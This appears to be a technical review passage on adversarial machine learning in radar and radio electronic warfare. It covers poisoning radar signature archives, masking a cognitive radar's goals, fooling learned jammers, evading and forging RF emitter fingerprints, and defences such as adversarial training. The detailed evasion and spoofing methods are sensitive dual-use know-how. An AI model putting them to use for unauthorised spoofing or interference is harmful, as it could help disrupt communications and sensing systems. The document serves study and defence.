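Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Spectrum Sensing With Adversarial Deep Learning*, used simulated radio networks to demonstrate poisoning of a classifier that decides whether a communication channel is free. The attacker inserts examples with switched labels into the training data, then transmits a specially designed waveform once the classifier is in use. They built this waveform from the low-energy parts of a chirp's spectrum, which makes it hard to notice. The poisoning is meant to leave the classifier reliable until the waveform arrives, so ordinary tests would not reveal it. Liu and colleagues report that combining the poisoning with the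 waveform outperformed traditional white-box attacks.

That experiment does not involve radar recognition or an ELINT archive, and no public demonstration against such an archive seems to exist. The result is hard to apply to ELINT mainly because Liu and colleagues' attacker can change both the signal and its label, while a radar's operator controls only the signal and the listener's analysts assign the label. An attacker would have to break into the archive to change both.

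Even correctly labelled signals might make a library worse at recognising other radars. Suppose type A sometimes transmits with a PRI of 700 µs in peacetime, only so that the signal will be recorded, and analysts correctly attribute it to A. They add 600 to 750 µs to A's entry as a second mode. Intercepts of type B whose frequency and pulse width fall in the overlap then match both entries, and a network trained on the archive learns that PRI no longer separates the two types.

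Broadcasting the 700 µs mode to contaminate the archive also reveals it, so the operator can no longer keep it in reserve. The operator could avoid this by broadcasting a signal the radar would never use in war, but analysts check whether a signal reflects a true capability or mode partly to filter out such signals. Under the US manual, reprogramming centres begin work without waiting for that assessment, which saves time in a real emergency but might also let a false signal influence an update before anyone has checked it.

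The amount of false data also matters. If an archive holds 2,000 recordings of type A, the operator needs about 105 false ones to make up 5% of the total. Only transmissions that a collector records count, and the operator cannot tell which those are. A rare radar with 20 recordings would be much easier to misrepresent, since one false recording would make up nearly 5%.

Replacing the library with a learned system would not remove the problem. Vedula and colleagues expect future systems to judge unfamiliar signals without consulting a stored list, but those systems would still have to train on data from the libraries. An error that an analyst could fix by editing one library entry would remain in the network's weights until someone retrained it.

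## Can a radar mislead a system that infers its mode or goals?

An aircrew that knows a radar's type still needs to know what the radar is doing. A multifunction radar can search a sector, track one aircraft or guide a weapon with the same antenna. An observer can infer its current work mode from the spacing and width of its pulses and how often the beam returns. A longer record, showing for example that the radar changes its waveform whenever a target turns, can also reveal the radar's goal. An observer who knows the goal can predict the radar's next choice or design jamming to exploit it.

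Engineers call a radar that adapts in this way cognitive. Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn a reward. Working out a cognitive radar's goal from its choices is a case of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from the actions. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) extends the method to a radar with several goals. It uses several neural networks to represent the possible rewards and matches each stretch of behaviour to one of those rewards.

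### Making a track look like a search

The open literature seems to contain no direct attack on a work-mode classifier, although such classifiers make mistakes even without one. A simple example shows roughly what a radar would have to give up to carry out an attack. The radar described earlier searches a 90° sector in 0.9 seconds, spending 20 milliseconds on each direction. If it tracks an aircraft by looking at it ten times a second, the aircraft's receiver detects a burst of strong pulses every 0.1 seconds, and the classifier labels the mode as tracking.

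The operator could hide the track by updating it only when the search beam passes. The classifier would reasonably label the pulses as a search, and the aircraft's crew would wrongly conclude that the radar was not following them. But an aircraft turning at 3 g can move 12 metres from its predicted position in 0.9 seconds, compared with 0.15 metres in 0.1 seconds. A 12-metre error matters little for surveillance but could be too large for guiding a weapon.

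The radar could also make a search look like a track, perhaps to make the aircraft's crew turn away. Ten extra looks a second at the aircraft would take 20% of the radar's time.

### Hiding the rule for switching modes

Jain, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information Approach for Masking the Sensing Plan*, try to hide the rule a radar uses to switch modes, rather than the mode itself. Their simulated radar has ten states, each a different level of signal relative to interference and noise. In each state it can scan or track, either finely or coarsely. When no one is observing the radar, the optimal rule assigns one action to each state. An observer who records the states and actions for long enough can estimate the rule and predict the radar's behaviour.

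The masked rule is meant to make that estimate less accurate. Fisher information measures how much a record reveals about an unknown quantity, and its inverse sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. Suppose the observer wants to know the probability p of a particular transition from one state. After n visits to that state, the variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p) / n.

If p is 0.5, the typical error is 16 percentage points after 10 visits and 5 points after 100. A radar can therefore make part of its rule hard to infer by rarely entering the states where that part applies.

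According to the formula that Jain and colleagues derive, a radar that changes only its choices can reveal less information by spending most of its time in one state. The part of the Fisher information that the radar can influence depends on the product of the shares of time it spends in each state. With two states, equal shares give a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09.

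Masking raises the operating cost. With a change of about 20% in the total cost, the simulated radar chose coarse tracking 95% of the time in the lowest state and 92% in the next, and it favoured coarse tracking in all the other states too. An observer could easily recognise such a radar's mode and predict its usual behaviour well. They would know least about the states the radar seldom enters, which might still matter in a crisis.

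### Working out a goal from two choices

An observer can learn faster by provoking the radar. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a drone that deliberately accelerates and records how the radar responds. The method comes from economics, where shoppers' purchases at different prices reveal what they value.

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021), in *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?*, describe the radar as such a shopper. The probe α is a list of numbers that says how strongly the target manoeuvres in each component of its motion, and these numbers act as prices. The response β says how precisely the radar measures each component, and these numbers act as quantities. The radar chooses the β that maximises its utility function u, which represents its goal, subject to a budget:

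α · β ≤ 1.

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. In the radar model, the budget limits the signal-to-noise ratio.

Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, says when a record of choices fits some utility function. The function must be continuous, increasing and concave, so that extra precision never becomes more valuable as the radar gets more of it. Such a function exists exactly when the observer can find positive numbers λ and numbers u that satisfy

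u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t α_t · (β_s − β_t)

for every pair of observations s and t. Here u_t is the value of response t to the radar, and λ_t is how much a slightly larger budget would have been worth. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020), an earlier application to radar, points out that the radar must use its whole budget each time, so α_t · β_t = 1.

With two observations, the inequalities become

u₂ − u₁ ≤ λ₁(α₁ · β₂ − 1)

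u₁ − u₂ ≤ λ₂(α₂ · β₁ − 1).

The term α₁ · β₂ is the cost of the second response at the first set of prices. Suppose the probes are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the radar responds with (0.2, 0.4) and then (0.4, 0.2). Each response would have cost only 0.8 at the other prices. The inequalities then require u₂ to be less than u₁ and u₁ to be less than u₂, which is impossible, so no goal of the permitted kind explains a radar that increases whichever component of its response has become more expensive.

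Now suppose the radar maximises the sum of the square roots of its two precisions. Its best responses are (0.67, 0.17) and (0.17, 0.67), and each would have cost 1.5 at the other prices. The inequalities hold if, for example, all four unknown numbers equal 1. The observer concludes that the radar has a goal and can build a utility function from the four numbers. Other numbers also satisfy the inequalities, so the observer is left with a set of possible goals.

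### Slightly worse choices

The true goal usually satisfies the inequalities by a margin. In the example, the true values are u₁ = u₂ = 1.22 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.61, which leave a margin of 0.31 in each inequality. Pattanayak and colleagues take a large margin to mean that the observer can be highly confident in a goal, so their radar chooses responses that reduce the margin of its true goal.

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, look for the responses that lose the least utility while meeting the condition

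masked margin ≤ (1 − η) × original margin,

where η is the share of the margin that the radar wants to remove. They solve this numerically. The table shows a simpler version of the two-probe example, in which the radar changes both responses by the same amount. The response to the second probe is the one shown with its two numbers swapped.

| Margin removed | Response to the probe (1, 2) | Utility | Loss |
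|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67, 0.17 | 1.225 | None |
| Half | 0.50, 0.25 | 1.207 | 1.4% |
| All | 0.33, 0.33 | 1.155 | 5.7% |

Removing the first half of the margin reduces utility only slightly, because utility changes very little near the best choice, but removing the rest reduces it by three times as much.

The observer still infers a goal from the altered responses, but it is the wrong one. The responses in the middle row are exactly those of a radar that maximises the product of the two precisions, and those in the bottom row fit a radar that maximises the smaller precision.

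In simulations with 50 probes, the more the radar masked its goal, the more performance it lost. For the same masking, a radar whose utility was the sum of the squared precisions needed a perturbation about a tenth the size of that needed by a radar with the other utility function tested. That comparison may be misleading, because Afriat's inequalities describe concave functions and a sum of squares is convex, so it can fail the inequalities before the radar masks anything. For example, if a radar measures one component and its precision rises from 1 to 2, the sum of squares rises by 3, but the inequality allows a rise of only 2.

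The 2022 paper also covers the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the radar's goal and wants to find its limits. Several targets each measure how much beam intensity the radar directs at them. They would have to pool these measurements to work out the limit on the radar's total intensity, so a single aircraft could not do it. The radar shifts its beam slightly to hide that limit.

### When the observer's measurements are noisy

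An observer measures the radar's responses with some error, so even a radar that isn't hiding its goal may fail the exact inequalities. The observer can instead calculate how far the inequalities must be relaxed to fit the record. If that is more than measurement noise would normally explain, the test classifies the radar as having no goal. The observer chooses the maximum share of radars with a goal, such as 5%, that the test may misclassify this way.

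In *Meta-Cognition*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) give the radar two aims: to lose little utility and to make its true goal more likely to fail the test. A weight sets how much the second aim matters. The table gives some of their simulated results for 20 probes with three components each.

| Weight on confusion | True goal fails, 5% test | Utility loss, 5% test | True goal fails, 20% test | Utility loss, 20% test |
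|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.001 | 36% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.005 | 61% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.043 | 79% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 74% | 0.077 | 83% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 93% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.4 |

The radar appears to cause a lot of confusion with only a small loss, but the paper does not specify whether the reported loss is an average or a total. The best response to one probe is worth about 1.2 in this simulation, so a loss of 0.043 is about 4% if it applies to each response, but only 0.2% if it is the total for all 20. With the 5% test, the loss also falls at the highest weight even though the confusion rises. The search method finds only local optima, so some of these responses probably lose more than necessary.

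The simulated observer's measurements were also very noisy. The measurement error had a standard deviation of 0.45, while the honest responses averaged about 0.17 per component. A more accurate receiver could be harder to confuse.

The percentages also give only the probability that the true goal fails, whereas the observer's test tries every permitted goal and reports "no goal" only if none fits. Pattanayak and colleagues prove that a record that would fit some goal without noise fails this wider test no more often than the chosen limit. If the masked responses fit a false goal, as they do in the two-probe example, an observer using the 5% test would therefore report "no goal" at most 5% of the time. Masking may be much better at hiding which goal a radar has than at making it appear to have none.

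### Misleading a jammer that learns

Some observers act on what they infer, for example by jamming the radar. In *Jamming Strategy Optimization through Dual Q-Learning Model against Adaptive Radar*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use reinforcement learning to choose the jamming. They explain that modern radars switch modes and also vary their pulses within each mode, which multiplies the number of situations a jammer has to handle. Their jammer does not need to identify the radar's mode or goal, because training links what it receives directly to an action.

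Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making*, attack a jammer of this kind by altering the radar's pulse parameters. The radar has no access to the jammer's network, so the attack starts by training a surrogate on examples of the jammer's behaviour. This is called behaviour cloning. In its usual form, the surrogate π learns to give a high probability to each action a that the jammer took after observing o:

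minimise −Σ log π(a | o).

The method also aligns the surrogate's internal parameters with the jammer's. The abstract does not explain how the radar can do this without knowing the jammer's parameters.

The surrogate supplies the gradients for the second step, which changes the pulse parameters so that the jammer is likely to choose a different action. The search uses momentum and makes large updates at first and smaller ones later. After every update, it clips each parameter to the range the radar permits.

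An invented surrogate shows what clipping does. It calculates

s = (PRI − 800) / 100 + 4 × (width − 1.2),

with both parameters in microseconds. It chooses noise jamming if s is positive, and false targets if s is negative. A radar with a PRI of 900 µs and a pulse width of 1.3 µs gives s = 1.4, so the jammer transmits noise. Cutting the PRI to just under 760 µs would change the decision, but suppose the radar cannot go below 850 µs. The search stops the PRI there and shortens the pulse instead, and the decision changes once the width drops below 1.075 µs. The shorter pulse carries 17% less energy, which reduces the radar's range by about 5%.

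Changing a jammer's decision helps the radar only if the new jamming does less harm than the old. Zhang and colleagues report that their altered pulses disrupted the jammers and improved the radar's detection of targets under jamming. The abstract gives no figures for either result or for the number of examples the surrogate needed.

### What the radar has to know

The three methods need different information about the other side.

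| Aim of the method | What the radar needs | What it assumes about the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a goal | The target's manoeuvres and the observer's test | Measures the radar's responses, exactly or with a known kind of noise |
| Hide a switching rule | A model of its own states and costs | Sees every state and action, and makes unbiased estimates |
| Mislead a jammer | Examples of what the jammer received and did | Follows a fixed, trained policy |

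Hiding a goal requires the most knowledge. The published method calculates the responses to a whole batch of probing manoeuvres at once, so the radar must know all of them before it first responds. When the observer's measurements are noisy, the method also uses that noise and the observer's limit on false rejections. A radar can measure manoeuvres by tracking the target, but it would have to guess the noise and the limit. Pattanayak and colleagues extend their method to other inference algorithms, but the radar must know which one the observer uses.

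Zhang and colleagues' radar faces a jammer that transmits, so it can record which jamming followed which pulses and check whether an altered pulse changed the jammer's behaviour. A radar facing a silent ELINT receiver can't make this check.

An observer that manoeuvres may reveal something about its beliefs. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026) develops filters that let a defender estimate what an attacker has inferred. A radar could try this on a drone that changes course after each response, but the estimate would depend on a good model of how the drone makes decisions.

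### An observer who expects deception

All three masking papers by Pattanayak and colleagues assume that the observer does not know about the masking. The two-probe example shows what changes if the observer knows. The table gives the response to the first probe for two radars with different goals.

| True goal | No masking | Half the margin removed | All the margin removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots | 0.67, 0.17 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.33 |
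| Product | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.42, 0.29 | 0.33, 0.33 |

An observer who records (0.50, 0.25) and knows nothing about masking will favour the product. If the observer knows that the radar removes half its margin, they can calculate the masked responses for each candidate goal and correctly identify the sum of square roots. Partial masking therefore depends on keeping the setting secret. Knowing only that some radars use masking is not enough to undo it, because both goals remain possible if the setting could be either none or half.

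Too much suspicion also causes errors. If the radar maximises the product without masking and the observer assumes half masking, the observer will wrongly choose the sum of square roots. *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (2025) studies this sort of mismatch in another field. In its model, each side reasons only a limited number of steps about the other, and the paper measures how well a system performs when the defender and the adversary reason to different depths.

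Removing all the margin prevents even an informed observer from telling the two goals apart, because both radars respond identically. But the radar then gives the same response to both probes, so it no longer adapts to the target. An observer who wanted to make the radar perform worse has therefore partly succeeded.

The observer can also choose probes that make masking reduce the radar's utility more. For example, it could replace the probes (1, 2) and (2, 1) with (1, 9) and (9, 1), which means manoeuvring much harder in one component than in the other. For the radar that maximises the sum of square roots, removing half the margin then lowers utility by 10.6% instead of 1.4%, and removing all of it lowers utility by 40% instead of 5.7%. The radar can stop masking and reveal its goal, or keep masking and track the target badly. An aircraft's structure and crew limit how hard it can manoeuvre,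 so the observer cannot increase this loss indefinitely.

Pattanayak and colleagues suggest treating this as a game in which the observer moves first and the radar responds, but they leave it for later work because the game may not have a single stable solution. The radar might do better by choosing which false goal to suggest. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), which does not concern radar, separates deception that leads the observer to any wrong goal from deception that leads it to a chosen one, a distinction much like that between evasion and impersonation. It adds a third kind, which leaves the observer undecided between two goals. This may suit a radar whose observer expects deception, because the observer could recognise that the radar was hiding its goal and still not know which of the two to prepare for.

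The limit on how accurately an observer can estimate a switching rule applies to any unbiased estimate, whether or not the observer knows about the masking. But an observer with outside knowledge can do better. If intelligence on an earlier version of the radar suggests that a probability is close to 0.5, the observer can combine that figure with ten new visits to the state and get a smaller error than the visits alone allow. The combined estimate leans towards the old figure, so it is biased and the limit doesn't apply. If the radar's designers have changed the rule since then, the old figure will mislead the observer.

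## Can one transmitter hide its identity or pass for another?

Disguising a radar's type, mode or goal may not hide which individual unit it is. A listener who recognises the unit can follow one ship from port to port, even if its sister ships carry the same model of radar. The ship's operator can try to hide the radar's signature or make it resemble that of another ship's radar.

Specific emitter identification (SEI) recognizes a transmitter by the signature that small hardware flaws leave in its signal. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Overview of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Extraction in Specific Emitter Identification*, describe SEI as using only external measurements of the signal. Changing the pulse's code alone doesn't remove the signature, because the same hardware sends the new code.

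### Where the signature comes from

*Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Specific Emitter Identification under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) models the received signal as

r(t) = [A(t) + ΔA(t)] exp(j[2πf₀t + φ(t) + Δφ(t) + θ₀]) + ν(t).

A and φ are the amplitude and phase the designer intended. ΔA and Δφ are the unintended changes the hardware adds, and they contain the transmitter's signature. The other terms are the frequency offset f₀, the starting phase θ₀ and the noise ν.

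The power amplifier contributes to both. An ideal amplifier would multiply every input by the same number, but a real one gives less gain near its limit and shifts the phase. Suppose two amplifiers of the same model turn an input amplitude a into 1.50a − 0.50a³ and 1.48a − 0.48a³. At full drive (a = 1) both give 1, and at half drive (a = 0.5) they give 0.688 and 0.680. A constant-amplitude pulse passes through half drive only as it rises and falls. A receiver taking 120 million samples a second would get six samples of a 50-nanosecond rise, out of 1,200 in a 10 µs pulse. The shape of the rise and fall also depends on the filters and on the circuit that switches the pulse on and off.

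The oscillator's frequency drifts slightly and its phase jitters. Because the jitter is random, a listener must measure its overall strength and pattern rather than compare it point by point. The average frequency is less useful to a moving listener because an error of one part in a million at 6,200 MHz is 6.2 kHz, as large as the Doppler shift for an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second.

Many radios also have an I/Q modulator, which builds the signal from two copies of a carrier a quarter of a cycle apart. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope*, give its effect as

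x′ = μx + νx*,

where x* is a mirror image of the signal. If the gains of the two copies differ by 2% and their phases are perfect, μ is 1.01 and ν is 0.01. A rising chirp then comes with a falling chirp 40 dB weaker.

### How clean the signal has to be

Engineers keep such flaws small so that the equipment works properly, which is why the signature is much weaker than the intended modulation. The table shows the faint falling chirp from the last example over a 1,200-sample pulse, assuming the listener first removes the main chirp and knows what to look for.

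| SNR of the pulse | Faint chirp relative to noise, one sample | After combining 1,200 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 25 dB | −15 dB | +16 dB |
| 10 dB | −30 dB | +1 dB |
| 0 dB | −40 dB | −9 dB |

Recognition declined similarly in White and colleagues' test of individual radios. Averaging 100 pulses could recover up to 20 dB, but only for flaws that stay the same from pulse to pulse. Telling two units apart is harder than detecting a flaw, because both units may have nearly the same flaw. Reflections also distort the signature. Chen and colleagues point out that recognition worsens when the balance between the direct signal and its reflections differs from the balance in training.

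### Why copying is harder than hiding

To hide, a transmitter only needs to make the classifier give any wrong answer. The hardware flaws that identify it leave only a faint signature, so a weak change to the signal can mask them. The 2022 paper on the robustness of specific emitter identification (SEI) tested this on recordings of 20 real transmitters. A change calculated to mislead the classifier, at −25 dB, cut recognition from 99% to below 10%, close to the 5% expected from guessing. White noise of the same power did much less damage. An even weaker change was enough on a second set of 20 simulated transmitters, whose flaws differed less.

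A transmitter may be able to hide its identity without a calculated attack. Abanto-Leon and colleagues (2020) added random phases to Wi-Fi signals to obscure the hardware's phase errors. A radar's operator could also replace the output amplifier, which would make part of the radar's stored signature outdated.

A forger has to reproduce one particular set of flaws with a transmitter that has flaws of its own. Suppose that, at one point in the pulse, the original radar's phase is 0.8° ahead of its design value. The forger's recorder adds 0.3°, so the recording is 1.1° ahead. The forger's transmitter then subtracts 0.5°, so an unmodified replay is 0.6° ahead instead of 0.8°.

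The forger can correct this by feeding the transmitter's output into the same recorder, which shows −0.2°. Subtracting that from 1.1° gives 1.3°, and sending 1.3° makes the transmitter emit the correct 0.8°. But this works only for details the recorder captures. If its filter smooths out a fast ripple on the pulse's edge, the forger can't copy the ripple, and a listener with a wider receiver may notice it is missing. A forger who can't make a perfect copy has to know how the listener's receiver filters and distorts the original to decide which details to get right.

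How closely a forgery must match the original depends on whether the receiver is choosing between known units or verifying a claimed identity. Suppose unit A's phase error averages 0.8° with a standard deviation of 0.1°, unit B's averages 2.0°, and a forgery of A comes out at 1.2°. A classifier that only chooses between A and B puts its boundary near 1.4° and labels the forgery A. Chen and colleagues also study verification, which checks whether a signal came from the unit it appears to come from. Their method measures how far the signal lies from that unit's average, relative to the unit's normal variation. The forgery is four standard deviations from A's average, so a limit of three would reject it. High success rates against a classifier that chooses from a fixed list of units can therefore exaggerate how good a forgery is.

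### Twenty LoRa devices

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both hiding a transmitter's identity and imitating another transmitter. They are a different team from the one that attacked waveform classifiers. They used LoRa devices, which are low-power radios that connect sensors and other small equipment. Each LoRa packet begins with eight identical chirps, so it resembles a radar signal more than most communication signals do.

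The team recorded fifteen LoPy4 boards and five Dragino shields from two metres away with a USRP N210 software-defined radio. Its networks recognised the first ten devices with more than 92% accuracy. The table gives the results of white-box attacks on a convolutional network using projected gradient descent. In the impersonation tests, the attacker tried to pass for a device labelled D7.

| Aim | Perturbation-to-signal ratio | Result |
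|---|---|---|
| Hide | −30 dB | Accuracy falls from 97.6% to 5.2% |
| Pass for D7 | −30 dB | 21.3% of packets labelled D7 |
| Pass for D7 | −25 dB | 71.6% labelled D7 |
| Pass for D7 | −5 dB | 98.9% labelled D7 |

If the ten devices sent equally many packets, about 10% really came from D7, so copying at −30 dB gained only about 11 percentage points. Near-certain copying took roughly 300 times the power that was enough for hiding. The hiding results aren't entirely consistent, because the paper states that success rises with power but reports 96.2% success at −54 dB, slightly more than at −30 dB.

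The team then gave the attacker less information. It computed a universal change using the first ten devices and tested it against a different type of network trained on the other ten. The change started only after the first two chirps and a further delay of up to a millisecond, since an attacker would first have to detect the packet. At −18 dB, it made the network misidentify 81.7% of packets, about 81 percentage points more than random noise of the same power. The paper's conclusion gives 80.5% for the combined test.

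The universal change never fooled the networks more than about 90% of the time, however strong it was. Ma and colleagues explain that a strong change makes the network assign every packet to one device, so the tenth of packets that did come from that device are still identified correctly. The two-thirds success rates in the waveform experiments may have the same cause. A strong change therefore hides nine of the ten devices, but the attacker doesn't choose which device they all appear to be.

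The experiment made all these changes directly in the processed spectrogram that the network reads, so no transmitter had to produce them. The decibel figures compare values in that image, and a transmitted change might need a different amount of power. The attacker also used recordings from the same type of receiver as the victim's, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the attacker guesses the victim's receiver wrongly.

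Li, Wang and colleagues' single-line pixel attack (2024) also alters the spectrogram. Ma and colleagues say it changes one line of the image but has to query the victim's system, which they consider impractical because the victim won't cooperate. A radar could not query an ELINT receiver either, because the receiver is silent. The radar might also be unable to produce the line, depending on its direction. It could plausibly add a line along the time axis, which would be a weak steady tone, but a saturated amplifier would largely flatten a line along the frequency axis, which would be a brief click.

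### Iridium satellites

In *SATversary* (2025), Smailes, Köhler and colleagues attacked SatIQ, a system that recognises transmitters on Iridium communication satellites. SatIQ reduces the start of each message to a fingerprint and accepts the message if the fingerprint's distance from a stored example is below a threshold. The team set the threshold so that 95% of genuine messages passed.

The team used SatIQ's own weights to calculate an interfering signal that would disrupt recognition. This signal made SatIQ reject half of the genuine messages at −40 to −30 dB relative to the satellite's signal. In earlier work, ordinary noise had to reach −2.7 dB to have the same effect, roughly 500 to 5,000 times as much power. The interference didn't have to match the phase of the satellite's signal.

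Copying was much less successful. The team replayed recorded messages from one software-defined radio to another through an emulator of a radio path. It then trained a generator to alter each message before transmission to cancel the distortion from the radios and the path. The table gives the equal error rate, which is SatIQ's error rate when its threshold is set so that it accepts false messages at the same rate as it rejects genuine ones. A higher rate is better for the forger, and guessing would give 50%.

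| Path between the radios | Plain replay | Replay with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cable only | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Rural, with line of sight | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Dense urban, without line of sight | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The correction helped greatly on the clear path but hardly at all on the cluttered one. It worked equally well on other radios of the same model, so it probably removed flaws common to that model. Some of the forger's signature remained. When Smailes and colleagues used the network they had trained against the generator to detect replays, its equal error rate was only 0.4%, even with radios it had not seen before, so SatIQ had missed detectable differences.

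Better equipment could change this result. Danev and colleagues (2010), cited in *SATversary*, copied signatures in a laboratory with an arbitrary waveform generator, which reproduces a recorded signal very precisely. *SATversary* excludes such instruments because many attackers can't afford them. Cost would matter less to a military, but the generator's output is weak, and the high-power amplifier that a radar needs would add its own signature.

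A forger can also try to shift the system's stored example toward their own signature instead of matching it. In the poisoning attack that Smailes and colleagues tested, the system replaces its example when an accepted message differs from it by more than a set amount, which is lower than the acceptance threshold. Suppose the forger's signature is 1.0 from the original example, and the system accepts anything within 0.3 of the current one. Messages at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 from the original are each accepted in turn and become the new example. The forger's own signature is then only 0.25 away, so the system accepts it. An ELINT service that updates signatures as radars age could face a similar problem, although an analyst who kept the older recordings would see the drift.

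### Wi-Fi transmitters and a silent listener

Yuan and Sahay (2025), in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, studied a situation with the same structure as ELINT, in which a transmitter alters its own signal and a passive eavesdropper still tries to recognise the hardware. They used recordings of 30 Wi-Fi transmitters, five trusted and 25 untrusted, and simulated an eavesdropper beside the intended receiver. They trained both the receiver and the eavesdropper on four days of recordings and tested them on a fifth.

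The eavesdropper only had to decide whether a transmitter was trusted, which it did with about 88% accuracy on unaltered signals. The transmitter calculated changes to its signal using the intended receiver's network, without access to the eavesdropper's. These changes cut accuracy to as little as 20% against an eavesdropper that used raw samples. Hiding and copying are the same thing in this test because there are only two possible answers, so any untrusted transmitter that escapes recognition passes for a trusted one.

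Yuan and Sahay then gave the eavesdropper a spectrogram instead. The changes mostly affected the highest or lowest frequencies, while the spectrogram network relied mainly on the middle ones. The eavesdropper's accuracy settled near 80% under strong changes when its network's design also differed from the receiver's, but fell to 60% in one test when the two designs were similar.

These figures offer the eavesdropper only limited reassurance, because the reported precision and recall imply that about three quarters of the ordinary test signals belonged to one class. If the attack tests had the same mix, an eavesdropper that always named that class would have been right about 75% of the time. The spectrogram clearly stopped the transmitter from reversing the eavesdropper's answers, but at high power it may have preserved little information about the hardware.

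The transmitter regained the advantage when it knew the eavesdropper's method and network. It calculated the change on the spectrogram and converted the result back into a signal, and the eavesdropper's accuracy fell steadily as the power rose. A radar's operator would rarely know those details about a foreign listener.

### Which steps to radar have support?

Radar pulses can carry signatures usable for identifying individual transmitters. White and colleagues showed this with radar waveforms from laboratory radios, and Gok, Alp and Arikan (2020) reported results from real radar measurements. But there appears to be no published attack on a system that recognises individual radars. Among attacks on other equipment, the work of Restuccia and colleagues (2020) comes fairly close because their tests included ADS-B, the pulsed signals aircraft use to report their positions. They gave the attacker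 full knowledge of the network.

The LoRa results support the idea that a weak change can hide the source of a chirp, but it is still an assumption that a high-power radar could transmit such a change accurately. If the radar alters only the phase, a change 30 dB weaker than the signal allows a shift of 1.8° per sample. The amplifier's own errors may be about that large, so the operator would have to measure each radar's output and recalculate the change as the hardware warms up or ages.

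Transfer of an attack to a military listener is also an assumption. A navy can record its own radars at close range, so it could train a surrogate network on the units it wants to hide. It would still have to guess the listener's receiver, a situation the LoRa experiments did not test.

Copying a sister ship's radar could be easier than copying a foreign one, because the navy can measure both units directly. It could even swap their amplifiers and oscillators. This would transfer the flaws in those parts, but not those in the antennas or the rest of each transmitter.

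## Which defences help the listener?

A listener can train its classifier on attacked signals, clean up each signal before classifying it, or have the classifier output "unknown" when its confidence is low. The listener can also check the result against measurements that the radar's waveform does not affect, such as the radar's location.

Nearly all the published tests of the first three defences used communication signals, and none seems to cover an ELINT classifier. The closest radar work is *A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2024), which tried to detect tampering in synthetic aperture radar images, pictures that a radar builds from its own echoes. The method first examines an image's spatial frequencies, then passes the remaining images to two networks, only one of which was trained on attacked images. It detected at least 95.73% of the altered images,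 but the abstract doesn't give the share of unaltered images that it flagged by mistake.

### Training on attacked signals

Adversarial training adds altered signals, with their correct labels, to the training data. Formally, it is a minimum-maximum problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the most damaging change within the limit. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the loss that remains after that attack. In practice, the software alternates between the two for each batch of signals.

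In the earlier four-number example, changing each number by 0.2 lowered the total for "chirp" from 0.95 to −0.05 and flipped the answer. Replacing the weights (1, −2, 0.5, −1.5) with (1, −1, 0.5, 0) gives a slightly lower total of 0.90, but the worst change of the same size lowers it only to 0.40, so the answer stays correct. Adversarial training tends to produce weights like these. However, the new classifier ignores the fourth number, even though that number might help it recognise other signals.

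Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Design method for signal modulation recognition oriented to adversarial robustness*, made two additions to this training and tested them on 18 types of shortwave radio signal. The first mixes pairs of training signals, for instance 70% of one and 30% of another, and weights the loss for the two labels in the same proportion. This gives the network more examples to learn from. The second replaces the usual loss with a margin loss:

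H = max(0, 1 + highest wrong score − correct score).

If the correct type scores 2.3 and the highest-scoring wrong type scores 1.8, the answer is right but the loss is still 0.5. Training continues to push the scores apart until the gap reaches 1, so an attacker has to shift them further to change the answer.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD | Seconds per training round |
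|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 19.8% | 4.0% | 113 |
| On FGSM attacks | 84.2% | 51.6% | 8.9% | 245 |
| On PGD attacks | 86.5% | 56.3% | 42.0% | 298 |
| On PGD attacks, with both additions | 90.7% | 61.5% | 48.7% | 306 |

According to the abstract, robustness rose by 7.07 percentage points and accuracy on unaltered signals fell by 1.61, but the two figures have different baselines. The gain is the average improvement over traditional adversarial training with PGD on three attacks (the two in the table and a seven-step PGD). The loss is relative to the undefended network. Compared with PGD training, accuracy on unaltered signals rose by 4.19 points.

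The true loss may be even smaller. The undefended network's scores also appear in a second table, for ordinary training with both additions. A third table gives scores exactly one point lower on all four tests for the same combination. If the lower scores are correct, and the main comparison used the network with both additions, the loss is 0.61 points.

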